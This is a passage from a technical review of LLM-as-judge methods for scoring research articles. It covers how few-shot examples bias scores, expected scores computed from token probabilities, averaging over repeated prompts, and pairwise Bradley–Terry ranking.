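The biases mostly shifted the probabilities in the same direction for every text, so the probabilities still carried information about the right answer. With one film-review prompt, the model labeled too many negative sentences positive. Raising the threshold for answering Positive from 50% to 68% would have made it right 94% of the time. Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which estimates such shifts by giving the model a meaningless input and then corrects for them.

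### How the copying might happen

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, trace majority-label and recency bias to attention, the part of a language model that moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A model has many attention heads, and each computes a weighted sum:

$$o = \sum_p \alpha_p v_p$$

Here $v_p$ is the information the head takes from position $p$, and $\alpha_p$ is the weight it gives to that position. The weights add up to 1, and a position gets more weight if its contents resemble those of the current position.

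The experiments used two raw models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, and replaced the real labels with "foo" and "bar" so that the models could learn what the labels meant only from the examples. In each model, the researchers found six heads that supported "foo" and six that supported "bar". Disabling the six that supported the correct label cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4% on average.

On this account, the model compares the new text with each example and gives more weight to the labels of examples that resemble it. Majority-label bias arises because the weights of examples with the same label add up. If ten examples resemble the new paper equally and eight of them are scored 3*, each gets a tenth of the weight that goes to examples, so 3* gets 80% of it. When the researchers removed one of two "foo" examples, the total weight on "foo" fell and the weight on "bar" rose, as expected. They attribute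 recency bias to the position information the model adds to each token, which gives later examples extra weight.

Adjusting the heads to counteract the two biases reduced them by only 22% and 17% on average, so most of the effect must come from something the adjustments didn't reach. The study also used deliberately meaningless labels, whereas a model already has associations with "3" and "internationally excellent". The mechanism could plausibly explain why a judge copies frequent scores, but this study didn't show it happening with ratings.

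### Vocabulary that suggests a score

The vocabulary of a field can also bias a judge towards one label. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, call this domain-label bias. In their example, a model classifies patients as sick or healthy from medical descriptions. Medical words occur more often in texts about sick people, so the model may lean towards "sick" regardless of the description.

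To measure the bias, they fed GPT-J strings of random words. With random English words, it had no preference between "hate" and "neutral". With random words from a collection of tweets, about half of them hateful, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|P(y\mid\text{random English words}) - P(y\mid\text{random words from the field})\right|$$

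If "no preference" means 0.5 for each label, the bias here is ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks with a large bias of this kind, GPT-J rarely did better than guessing.

Examples did not solve the problem. On a measure that gives each label equal weight, GPT-3 averaged 51.5 out of 100 across three tweet tasks without examples, 47.4 with eight and 48.0 with 16.

Abstracts have a distinctive vocabulary too. Words such as "novel", "robust" and "significant" might make 3* likely before the model has processed the description of the research. Fei and colleagues did not test ratings of research, but one could easily adapt their method by asking a judge to score random words from many abstracts. A modern assistant may give such text 1* because it is nonsense, so the result would need careful interpretation.

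### When the examples act as base rates

Following the majority is not always a mistake. A base rate is the proportion of papers in a pool that deserve each score, and a good judge of individual papers should take it into account. Suppose that only 3* and 4* are possible. Bayes' rule gives the odds of 4* against 3*:

$$\frac{P(4^*\mid\text{paper})}{P(3^*\mid\text{paper})} = \frac{P(\text{paper}\mid 4^*)}{P(\text{paper}\mid 3^*)}\times\frac{P(4^*)}{P(3^*)}$$

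The first factor on the right is the evidence from the paper itself, and the second is the base rate. For example, a paper's abstract might be twice as typical of 4* articles as of 3* articles. If the prompt has equal numbers of 3* and 4* examples and the model takes both grades to be equally common, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of 4*, which gives 4* a probability of 0.67.

Now suppose the prompt contains eight 3* examples and two 4* examples, and the model treats their proportions as base rates. The odds of 4* become 2 × 2/8, or 1 to 2, so its probability falls to 0.33. The most probable score changes from 4* to 3*, although the paper is the same. To get a 4*, an abstract would now have to be more than four times as typical of 4* articles as of 3* articles.

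If 80% of the pool really is 3*, the flip is correct. Imagine a pool of 100 papers, 80 of them 3* and 20 of them 4*. The abstracts of 12 of the 4* papers (60%) and 24 of the 3* papers (30%) look promising, so a 4* paper is twice as likely as a 3* paper to have a promising abstract. A judge that uses the base rates gives every paper a 3* and is right 80% of the time. A judge that assumes the two scores are equally common gives the 36 promising papers a 4* and the rest a 3*. It is right about 12 of the promising papers and 56 of the rest, or 68% in all.

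But the second judge is more useful to a department looking for its best work. Its 36 papers include 12 of the 20 that deserve a 4*, while 36 papers chosen at random would include about seven. The first judge gives all 20 a 3*. Its probability of 4* is 0.33 for a promising paper and 0.125 for any other, but that difference is lost when it reports only a single whole-star score.

So examples that match the true base rates suit a user who wants the most accurate score for each paper, while balanced examples suit one who wants to find the best papers from single whole-number answers. Examples meant to match the base rates can still mislead if they come from the wrong pool, as when someone uses REF articles to judge a journal's ordinary submissions. Ten examples are also too few to represent a pool reliably. If a pool were half 3* and half 4*, ten random examples would include eight or more with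 the same score about 11% of the time.

A model may also count the base rate twice. If it already favours 3* over 4* by 4 to 1 without examples, and the examples add another factor of 4, the odds of 4* for the same paper become 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/8, and the probability of 4* drops to 0.11. This is a real risk, since Gemma 3 gave 95% of articles a 3* without examples.

### What newer models do with a lopsided mix

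Models don't necessarily use examples in this orderly way. In Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small tuned model from 2024. It had to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct ones. The researchers kept 200 answers from each of two datasets fixed and changed only the four examples that the judge saw:

| Examples marked as acceptable | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
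|---|---|---|
| One of four | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of four, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two of four, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three of four | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three acceptable examples, the judge became far too lenient. On NExT-QA, it accepted 66 answers that people had rejected and rejected only seven that they had accepted. Making only one example in four acceptable did not make the judge stricter, which suggests that it wasn't using the examples as a guide to how often answers are acceptable.

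Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards acceptance, so lenient examples have a large effect while strict ones only cancel the bias. Their figures offer little support for this. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did on NExT-QA and about as many on MSVD-QA. The asymmetry also depends on only one unbalanced set of examples in each direction, and the lenient set contained a different mix of question types. The jump in acceptance is large, but it is still unclear whether the effect runs only one way. Ahmad and colleagues tested only yes-or-no verdicts and say that the result may not hold for rating scales.

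### Numerical scores

For numerical scoring, the order of the examples seems to matter more than their mix of scores. *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2024) tested three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 on 72 essays by learners of English, rated on a five-point scale. The three examples in a prompt were essays with scores of 2, 3 or 4. The study tried all 27 ordered combinations of these scores, each with three different sets of essays. A regression then separated the effect of the number of examples with each score from the effect of the last example's score.

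With the same mix of examples, ending on one scored 4 instead of one scored 2 raised the GPT-3.5 versions' essay scores by 0.27 to 0.38 points, based on the regression coefficients. It changed the GPT-4 versions' scores by at most 0.06 points.

The number of examples with each score had smaller effects. Yoshida reports majority-label bias in GPT-3.5, but not all the coefficients are in the direction this bias predicts. In the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, more low-scoring examples were associated with slightly higher scores, perhaps because an ordinary essay looked better by comparison. The mix of examples had no significant effect on GPT-4's scores. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 agreed best with the human raters when the prompt contained no examples.

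Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026), in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, used a much larger open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to score transcripts of interviews for healthcare courses from 1 to 7 on nine qualities such as empathy. The human scores were bunched, with 85% at 4, 5 or 6. The researchers took low, medium and high examples from the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so even a low example probably scored 3 or 4.

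They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical scores, about 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large differences most. For one interview question, it was 0.215 without examples. With them it was:

| Number of examples | All low | All medium | All high | At least one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.263 | 0.257 | – |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.262 | – |
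| 3 | 0.329 | 0.299 | 0.280 | 0.363 |
| 4 | 0.274 | 0.250 | 0.212 | 0.329 |

One example of each kind worked best, and low-scoring examples worked better than high-scoring ones. The model tended to score too high, so low-scoring examples may have helped mainly by lowering all its scores. This would raise kappa, but so would subtracting a constant from every score.

Huynh and colleagues say that with four or more examples, the scores became heavily biased towards the score of the last example. They don't report how often the model gave each score, so it is hard to tell how strong this bias was, but the model can't always have given the last example's score. The mixed set of four is listed as low, low, medium, high. If the prompt used that order, the last example was a high one, yet the set's kappa of 0.329 was well above the 0.212 for four high examples.

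In this study, choosing examples that resembled the text to be scored worked less well than using the fixed mix. With the three most similar transcripts as examples, kappa was 0.292. Most transcripts had high scores, so most of the retrieved ones did too. A department that retrieved similar REF articles as examples would have the same problem, because most of those articles would be 3* or 4*.

Examples did help a newer model, Llama 4 Maverick, score two sets of school essays. Removing the low-, medium- and high-scoring examples lowered kappa from 0.638 to 0.508 on one set and from 0.663 to 0.503 on the other.

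Having one example at each level does not guarantee a good spread of answers, however. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024), models read short stories and answered questions such as whether the fake concert in the story was still a concert. The prompt contained one example of each of the five possible answers, from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". The raw version of Llama 2 70B answered 32% of the questions correctly with the examples and 70% without them. After seeing an example answered "Unsure", it gave that answer to many questions, and the researchers always counted "Unsure" as wrong.

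"Unsure" was the third of the five example answers. It was neither the most frequent nor the last, so majority-label bias and recency bias don't explain why the model settled on it. Perhaps the example made a rarely used option more available.

In the tables of Ross and colleagues, five of the seven tuned models did better without examples, although they report only three in the text. The test had only 56 questions, so most of these differences amount to about four answers. Balanced examples also failed to prevent clustering in the test by Zhu and colleagues, where GPT-5-mini, a more recent model, still gave half of its papers an 8.

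None of these studies varied the mix of example scores for research papers or for a leading 2026 model. Examples influenced GPT-4 much less than GPT-3.5, so they may influence the newest models even less. However, Llama 3.1 8B is newer than both and was easily influenced, so a model's release date is a poor guide to how much examples will affect its scores.

### One example at each star level

Thelwall and Mohammadi ran the most direct test on research papers, comparing prompts with and without examples on their 2,780 health and life science articles. For each of the six fields, they found two articles at each star level from outside the test set, 48 in all. Each prompt with examples included one of the two articles at each level, chosen at random. They scored every test article five times, choosing the examples again each time, and averaged the five scores. Each article was therefore usually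 scored with five of the 16 possible combinations of examples.

Thelwall and Mohammadi tested ten models with and without examples. Adding examples raised the rank correlation with Thelwall's own article scores for six models, and with the departmental averages for nine. If examples made no difference and the models were independent, at least six of ten would improve by chance 38% of the time, and at least nine of ten about 1% of the time. But the models were not independent, because they all scored the same articles, so the improvement in nine of ten is weaker evidence than the 1% figure suggests. Thelwall and Mohammadi call the evidence weak, though the gains were substantial for some models, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1 32B.

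Average scores did not systematically fall when every prompt included a 1* example, which might have been expected to encourage low scores because the models had given no 1*s without examples. Recency bias could have kept scores up, because the 4* example seems to have come last. Replies that listed the examples put them in order from 1* to 4*. The study did not vary the order, so this explanation is only a guess.

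Llama 4 Scout sometimes scored all four examples as well as the article it was supposed to judge, and the researchers suspect that this explains its poor results with examples. Magistral occasionally did the same. A program that takes the first score in such a reply would record the score of an example.

In their written replies, models used the examples in different ways. Qwen3 32B often compared the new article with them explicitly, reasoning for instance that a study did not reach the level of the 4* example. Such comparisons can be far-fetched even within one field. In one reply, it compared a study relevant to forest management with work on planarians, a kind of flatworm. Gemma 3 never seemed to mention the examples, yet it was among the models that improved most. The style of its reports did change, with the word "evaluation" appearing in 98% of them without examples and 49% with examples.

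Thelwall and Mohammadi therefore suggested another explanation. The examples changed from run to run, so the five prompts for each article all differed, and this variety may have produced a wider range of scores to average. If so, the models learned little or nothing from the examples, and other changes to the prompt might work as well. Thelwall's later experiments in *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* fit this idea, since Gemma 3 ranked articles better with wordings that made its answers vary more between runs.

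The direct evidence for the explanation is weaker. The researchers point to plots in which scores were more spread out with examples, slightly for Qwen3 and greatly for Llama 4 Scout. But each point in those plots is an average of five runs, so the plots show differences between articles, not between runs of the same article. Comparing five runs with the same four examples against five runs with new ones would be more convincing.

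Every prompt contained exactly one example at each star level, so this experiment does not test whether scores cluster around the example score that appears most often. The results don't show what would happen with eight 3* examples and two 4* examples.

### Testing a set of examples

To find out, a user has to try several mixes on the same papers, with the same number of runs for each. With eight examples, the versions could be:

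| Version | Examples | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | None, but with slightly different wording in each run | – |
| Balanced | Two at each star level | No examples |
| Mostly 3* | Five at 3*, one at each other level | Mostly 2* |
| Mostly 2* | Five at 2*, one at each other level | Mostly 3* |
| Shuffled | The balanced set, with the scores moved to the wrong articles | Balanced |

The example articles should not come from the test set. The REF's individual scores no longer exist, so someone has to grade the examples, preferably two people who agree on each grade. With so few examples, one wrong grade could seriously distort the model's scores.

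Comparing the two lopsided mixes shows how closely the model's scores follow the frequencies in the examples. The share of 3*s among the examples is 62.5% in one mix and 12.5% in the other, a difference of 50 points. If the model gives 3* to 90% of papers with the first mix and 80% with the second, its output has moved by 10 points, a fifth of the change in the examples. A ratio near 0 means the frequencies have little effect on the scores, and a ratio near 1 means the scores reproduce them. Comparing the mostly-3* mix with no examples would be less informative, because a model that already gives 95% of papers a 3* can barely increase that share.

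With 100 papers, the difference between two shares can have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so a shift of 10 points could be due to chance. With 400 papers, the margin is at most 7 points. Even a clear shift doesn't show whether the model is copying a number or using the examples as base rates. The rank correlation matters more, because if it stays about the same when the mix of examples changes, the examples have mainly raised or lowered the scores overall. If it falls, they are making it harder to tell papers apart by their scores.

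The particular articles used as examples can affect the scores, so each version of the prompt needs to be tested with several draws of examples. Ahmad and colleagues recommend at least four. With a single example, the acceptance rate in their NExT-QA tests ranged from 53% to 71% depending on the draw, although the example also influenced the model that wrote the answers.

To check for recency bias, the user can move the last example to the front after each run. After eight runs, every example has been last once, and the user can group the answers by the score of the last example. If 3* is much more common when the last example is a 3*, the order is affecting the scores, and the user should keep rotating the examples in the final procedure so that the same score isn't always last.

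The number of examples also needs testing, because Huynh and colleagues got worse results with four than with three. Sets of four and eight can have the same balanced mix of scores, but a single example can't be balanced, so different runs should use single examples with different scores.

Shuffling the scores tests whether the model learns from the examples. The articles and the number of times each score appears stay the same, but a 1* article might now be labelled 4*. If the ranking gets worse, the model was using the link between articles and scores. If it doesn't, the benefit of the examples came from something else, such as their format or the variety they add. That would not be surprising, because Yu and Ananiadou cite earlier research in which random labels did little harm, apparently because models could rely on what they had already learned about what the labels mean. Star ratings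 also have familiar meanings.

Comparing against a prompt without examples is fair only if the wording of that prompt also varies between runs. Otherwise a gain could come entirely from averaging over different prompts, which doesn't require examples. If the balanced set of examples does no better than a few rewordings of the plain request, the user may as well leave the examples out, since eight of them make each prompt about nine abstracts long.

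## Getting a finer ranking from probabilities, repeated answers and comparisons

A model that scores nearly every article 3* may still lean towards a higher score for some articles than for others. The four imaginary articles mentioned earlier, from *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores*, illustrate this. The model scored each one five times:

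| Article | Human score | Model's five scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4* | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 3* | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 2* | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 |
| D | 1* | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

Thirteen of the 20 scores are wrong, and 3* is the most frequent score for every article. The averages still put the articles in the human order, because the occasional 2* went to a weaker article and the occasional 4* to a stronger one. Keeping only the most frequent score would give every article 3* and lose this order. As *TrustJudge* (2025) points out, a judge can then give two texts equal scores and still prefer one of them in a direct comparison.

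Five runs may be too few to detect such a lean. If the model gives article A a 4* one time in five, there is a 33% chance that five runs will include no 4* at all, and A will tie with B. For the earlier pair of papers with mirror-image distributions and expected scores of 3.10 and 2.90, averaging more runs gives these results:

| Runs per paper | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
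| 1 | 26% | 66% | 8% |
| 5 | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| 30 | 95% | 2% | 3% |

### Reading the score probabilities

Some providers return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the reply, which gives the lean without so many runs. The calculation has five steps:

1. Ask for a score and nothing else, and request the alternatives for each token.
2. Find the token in the reply that contains the score.
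3. Among the alternatives for that token, keep the ones that are valid scores.
4. Divide their probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
5. Use these probabilities to calculate the expected score.

More than one token can stand for the same score, such as "3" and "three". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict. For scores, if $q(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ and $V_s$ is the set of tokens that mean score $s$, this gives

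$$p(s)=\frac{\sum_{v\in V_s}q(v)}{\sum_{s'}\sum_{v\in V_{s'}}q(v)},\qquad \text{expected score}=\sum_s s\,p(s)$$

Thelwall and Yang print a full example from ChatGPT-4o mini, which replied "Score: 3*". The provider reports natural logarithms of probabilities, so the user has to exponentiate them. At the position of the "3", the five likeliest tokens were:

| Token | Log probability | Probability |
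|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.00323 | 0.99678 |
| 2 | −5.75323 | 0.00317 |
| 4 | −9.87823 | 0.00005 |
| a space | −17.37823 | 0.00000003 |
| three | −19.62823 | 0.000000003 |

Thelwall and Yang ignored numbers written as words because they were rare. They gave 1* a probability of zero because it was not in the list. This is safe here because a missing token can't be more probable than the fifth one. The other three probabilities add up to almost exactly 1, so the expected score is 3 × 0.99678 + 2 × 0.00317 + 4 × 0.00005 = 2.997.

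This is only slightly below 3, but the direction is clear because the model was about 62 times as likely to answer 2* as 4*. Without these probabilities, you would have to run the model about 315 times, on average, to see one 2*.

It is easy to take the probability from the wrong token. In the same reply, the first token was "Score", and the probability of a "3" there was only 0.0006. Thelwall and Yang limited replies to five tokens so that the first star rating would be the final score and not part of a discussion. Occasionally the limit cut off the reply before the score, as when the model used all five tokens on "Based on the provided abstract".

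The probabilities also vary from run to run. When Thelwall and Yang sent the same request about another article five times, the reply was 3* each time, but the expected scores were 3.10, 3.18, 3.08, 3.18 and 3.08. The probability of 4* was 18% in two runs and 8% in two others. A gap of a few hundredths between two papers may therefore disappear if the request is repeated, and Thelwall and Yang recommend averaging five runs.

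The probabilities also reflect any bias the model has toward particular numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* corrects for this bias before calculating the expected score.

### How much the probabilities help

Thelwall and Yang tested the method on 96,800 REF articles, scoring each five times with ChatGPT-4o mini. They compared it with the standard prompt, which lets the model write a report, and measured how well each method's scores rank-correlated with departmental averages in each of the 34 REF fields. Expected scores had the highest correlation of all the methods in 24 fields, which contained 98% of the articles, but the improvement was small. In the arts and humanities, expected scores did best in only three of ten fields, though some of those fields have so few articles (55 in classics) that chance could easily determine which method has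 the highest correlation.

The gain from using the probabilities had to offset the loss from a worse prompt. When Thelwall and Yang used only the most probable score from the short replies, the correlation was lower than with the standard prompt, presumably because writing a report helps the model judge the article. They suggest that averaging many standard replies, perhaps 100, might do even better than using the probabilities, but it would cost much more.

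*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation* gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same prompts for both kinds of score from ChatGPT 4.1-mini. Across the 58 wordings, the average correlation with Thelwall's own scores was 0.400 for the model's stated scores and 0.486 for the expected scores calculated from its probabilities. The lowest correlation for any wording with expected scores (0.442) was nearly as high as the highest with stated scores (0.448).

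The advantage extends beyond research papers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models judge pairs of chatbot answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The models scored the two answers separately, scored them together, or judged which was better. The mean of the judgment distribution was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases.

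Most of the difference came from ties. When the models scored answers separately from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation, GPT-4o's modal scores tied on 17% of the pairs in the larger dataset and Llama 3.1 8B's on 35%. On those tied pairs, the expected scores favoured the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. With a scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o's modal scores still tied on 20% of pairs and Llama's on 24%.

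### Asking for percentages

A user who can't see the token probabilities might ask the model how likely each score is. Thelwall and Yang tried this on the same 96,800 articles, asking ChatGPT-4o mini for four percentages that add up to 100.

More than half the replies gave the same percentages: 10% for 1*, 20% for 2*, 40% for 3* and 30% for 4*, so all those articles get the same expected score of 2.9. The correlations with departmental averages were much lower than with the standard prompt. Using the level with the highest percentage as the score worked slightly better than weighting by the percentages, but it still worked badly.

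The percentages also failed to predict the model's own scores. For articles with the 10-20-40-30 pattern, more than 90% of the scores it gave were 3*, and none were 1*. The pattern is a somewhat plausible description of how experts grade, and it may be closer to the spread of human scores than the model's own scores are. But it is useless for ranking because it is the same for most articles.

Newer models may do better. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, with recent GPT judges, a well-designed request for stated confidence worked better than expected scores from token probabilities, reversing the earlier pattern. The study covers LLM judges in general, so it would need repeating on research papers. A quick check is to send a model 100 abstracts and count how many different sets of percentages it returns.

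Some research on opinions and preferences also favours stated percentages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses them because an earlier study by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto had found that they worked better than token probabilities. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on travel destinations. When asked for a distribution, the model produced a varied one, but its answers were much less varied when it was asked repeatedly for a single destination. The goal in these studies was a realistic spread of answers across many people. Ranking papers instead requires percentages that change in the right direction from one paper to the next.

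### What written reasoning does to the probabilities

Letting a model explain itself before it gives a score may improve its judgment, but it makes the token probabilities less informative. If $r$ stands for one of the many reports the model could write about a paper, the probability of each score is

$$P(\text{score}\mid\text{paper})=\sum_r P(r\mid\text{paper})\,P(\text{score}\mid r,\text{paper})$$

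Suppose that 80% of the reports a model might write lead to a 3* and 20% to a 4*, and that each report almost completely determines the score that follows. The expected score is 3.2. But a single run produces only one report, and the token probabilities after it will be nearly 100% for 3* or nearly 100% for 4*. The uncertainty is about which report the model will write, so only repeated runs can reveal it.

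*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to use token probabilities to detect verdicts that judges had considered but not given. The judges had already decided in their written reasoning, so the verdict token only repeated the decision. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found the same effect in emotion ratings from 1 to 5. With thinking switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen 3 Omni nearly always gave one score a probability close to 100%.

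Wang and colleagues measured how much narrower the distribution becomes and what this does to accuracy. The figures below are for answers scored separately. The standard deviations are averages after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, and the accuracies are for expected scores:

| Judge | Standard deviation, with explanation | Standard deviation, without | Accuracy, with explanation | Accuracy, without |
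|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.103 | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.060 | 0.101 | 72.7% | 79.3% |

Dropping the explanation helped Llama considerably but made little difference to GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt in each setting. They also did not average over several explanations, which might have restored the lost information.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), by contrast, found that models were more accurate and less easily biased with thinking enabled than the same kind of model without it. In a multilingual test, they scored 84.45 on average with thinking and 75.57 without. For research papers, however, Thelwall and Mohammadi found no clear advantage for reasoning models, which took roughly five to ten times as long. They suggest that an abstract may contain too little to reason about.

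Thelwall and Mohammadi also noticed that the reasoning models' scores, averaged over five runs, were more spread out across articles. This is consistent with the findings of Wang and colleagues, because reasoning can make a model put nearly all its probability on one score within each reply and still lead to different scores in different replies or for different papers.

### Averaging over runs and wordings

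Repeating the request works with any model, even if its probabilities aren't visible. Thelwall and Mohammadi compared single scores with averages of five scores in 16 contexts, and the averages had the higher rank correlation in all of them.

How much averaging helps depends on how similar the answers are. If single scores have a correlation of $r$ with the human scores and $\rho$ with each other, the average of $n$ scores has a correlation of

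$$r_n=r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

When $\rho$ is close to 1, the model gives nearly the same scores each time, so averaging barely helps. When $\rho$ is lower, averaging cancels out the random part of the scores. But even averaging an unlimited number of answers can't raise the correlation above $r/\sqrt{\rho}$, because it doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes every time.

Changing the wording between requests lowers $\rho$. For five models, *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation* averaged the scores from all 58 of its prompts, with one answer to each:

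| Model | Average for one prompt | Best single prompt | All 58 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.1-mini | 0.400 | 0.448 | 0.523 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.186 | 0.403 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.433 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.224 | 0.257 | 0.417 |
| Magistral | 0.081 | 0.206 | 0.286 |

For every model, the average beat the best single prompt, and a user without human scores could not have known which prompt was best. Averaging matters most for Llama 4 Scout, whose weakest prompt had a correlation of only 0.027.

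This comparison sets 58 answers against one, so it doesn't show whether the variety of wordings mattered or only the number of answers. The experiments with Gemma 3 27B separate the two by always using ten answers. Ten answers to slightly different prompts did better, on average, than ten answers to the same prompt in all 15 groups of prompts that scored every article, with an average gain of about 0.03. In 11 of the groups, the mixture also matched or beat the best individual prompt.

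Sending 58 requests per article is unnecessary. The formula is exact only for Pearson correlations and equally good prompts, but it can give a rough estimate of what fewer requests would achieve. ChatGPT's correlations of 0.400 and 0.523 imply that $\rho$ is about 0.58. Averaging five wordings would then give about 0.49 and ten would give 0.51. DeepSeek would benefit more from further requests because its answers agreed less with each other. Five wordings would give it about 0.35 and ten about 0.38.

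By this estimate, a single ChatGPT request with token probabilities (0.486) performs about as well as five ordinary answers. Averaging the expected scores over all 58 prompts gave 0.523, the same as averaging the stated scores, so the two methods seem to recover mostly the same information.

### Access and cost

Whether a user can read the probabilities depends on the provider. In April 2025, Thelwall and Yang could get at most five alternatives per token from OpenAI and none from Gemini. *Auditing the Judge* reports a limit of 20 for one commercial service. According to *LLMbench* (2026), token probabilities are available for OpenAI models and for Gemini from version 2.0 onwards, but *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that providers increasingly restrict or remove them. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can see every probability.

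Five alternatives are usually enough to cover four star levels. On a scale of 0–9, they could leave out half the scores, although the missing scores would usually be unlikely ones.

Probabilities are harder to get for scores that take several tokens, because the reply shows alternatives only along the one sequence the model generated. With an open model, the user can calculate the probability of every permitted answer separately. This is practical for a scale with seven half-star values, but larger sets of answers soon require a lot of computation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* estimates that covering 300 three-letter airport codes would take 300 to 900 passes through the model for each distribution.

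Each repeat also resends the instructions and the abstract. The REF guidance alone fills about a page and a half, so the input makes up much of the text processed. The token-probability method shortens the output, with a limit of five tokens instead of the standard prompt's 1,000, and needs fewer repeats.

### Comparing papers in pairs

Instead of asking for a score, a user can show the model two papers and ask which is better. The model then has no favourite number to fall back on. To turn the results into a ranking, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each paper $i$ a quality score $\theta_i$ and assumes that the probability of paper $i$ beating paper $j$ is

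$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

A computer then finds the scores that make the observed results most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so one paper's score can be set to zero.

Suppose a judge compares each pair of papers A, B and C 15 times. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times and A beats C 12 times. The best-fitting values of $e^{\theta}$ are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, which correspond to quality scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. With these values, the probability is 4/6 that A beats B, 2/3 that B beats C and 4/5 that A beats C. Over 15 comparisons per pair, the expected numbers of wins are 10, 10 and 12, which match the observed results.

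The model can also rank two papers that the judge never compared. Odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C would imply odds of 4 to 1 for A over C even if the judge had not compared A with C, so a ranking doesn't require every possible comparison.

A paper that wins all its comparisons has no finite best score, because a higher score always fits the results better. A small penalty that pulls all the scores towards zero solves this. If the judge may call a draw, the user needs one of the extended versions of the model that *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) mentions. That study collected repeated judgments of each pair of arguments and kept only the majority verdict. Entering every judgment into the model would preserve more information, since a 2–1 result is weaker evidence than 3–0.

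### How many comparisons

A set of $n$ papers contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 4,950 for a department with 100 articles and 499,500 for a conference with 1,000 submissions. Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, compared only 4% of the possible pairs for 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2025. In each round, they paired the papers at random and had GPT-5-mini choose a winner from each pair, based on up to ten pages of text.

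They measured the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper would rank above a randomly chosen rejected one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. The full 40 rounds cost about $120, so the costs of the shorter versions below are proportional estimates:

| Rounds | Comparisons | Approximate cost | Accepted paper ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,500 | $15 | 0.652 |
| 10 | 5,000 | $30 | 0.686 |
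| 20 | 10,000 | $60 | 0.701 |
| 40 | 20,000 | $120 | 0.708 |

Ten rounds gave most of the benefit, and doubling from 20 to 40 added less than 0.01, even though the scores were still imprecise. When a paper's opponents are about as good as it is, $m$ comparisons give its quality score a standard error of roughly $2/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.32 after 40 rounds. The difference between two papers' scores then has a standard error of about 0.45, as large as the gap at which one paper would beat the other 61% of the time. More rounds would measure such small preferences better, but the model's preferences only partly match the conference's decisions.

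Comparisons help only if there are enough of them, however. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, had GPT-4o mini compare 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024 in random pairs. With about 1,000 comparisons, the selected papers were little better than a random selection, because about three quarters of the papers would not have appeared in any comparison. The results improved steadily up to about 100,000 comparisons, or 28 per paper, and more slowly after that. The researchers paid about $1,350 for three million comparisons.

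### Order effects and cycles

Pairwise comparison keeps a model from giving many papers the same favourite score, but the model can instead favour whichever paper is in a particular position in the pair. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*, found that an untrained Qwen2.5 7B strongly favoured one position. This bias carried over into the Bradley–Terry ranking. A paper's rank depended on its identification number, apparently because the numbers determined which paper came first in each pair.

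Showing the model every pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position but requires twice as many judgments. Choosing the order at random also works if each paper has enough comparisons.

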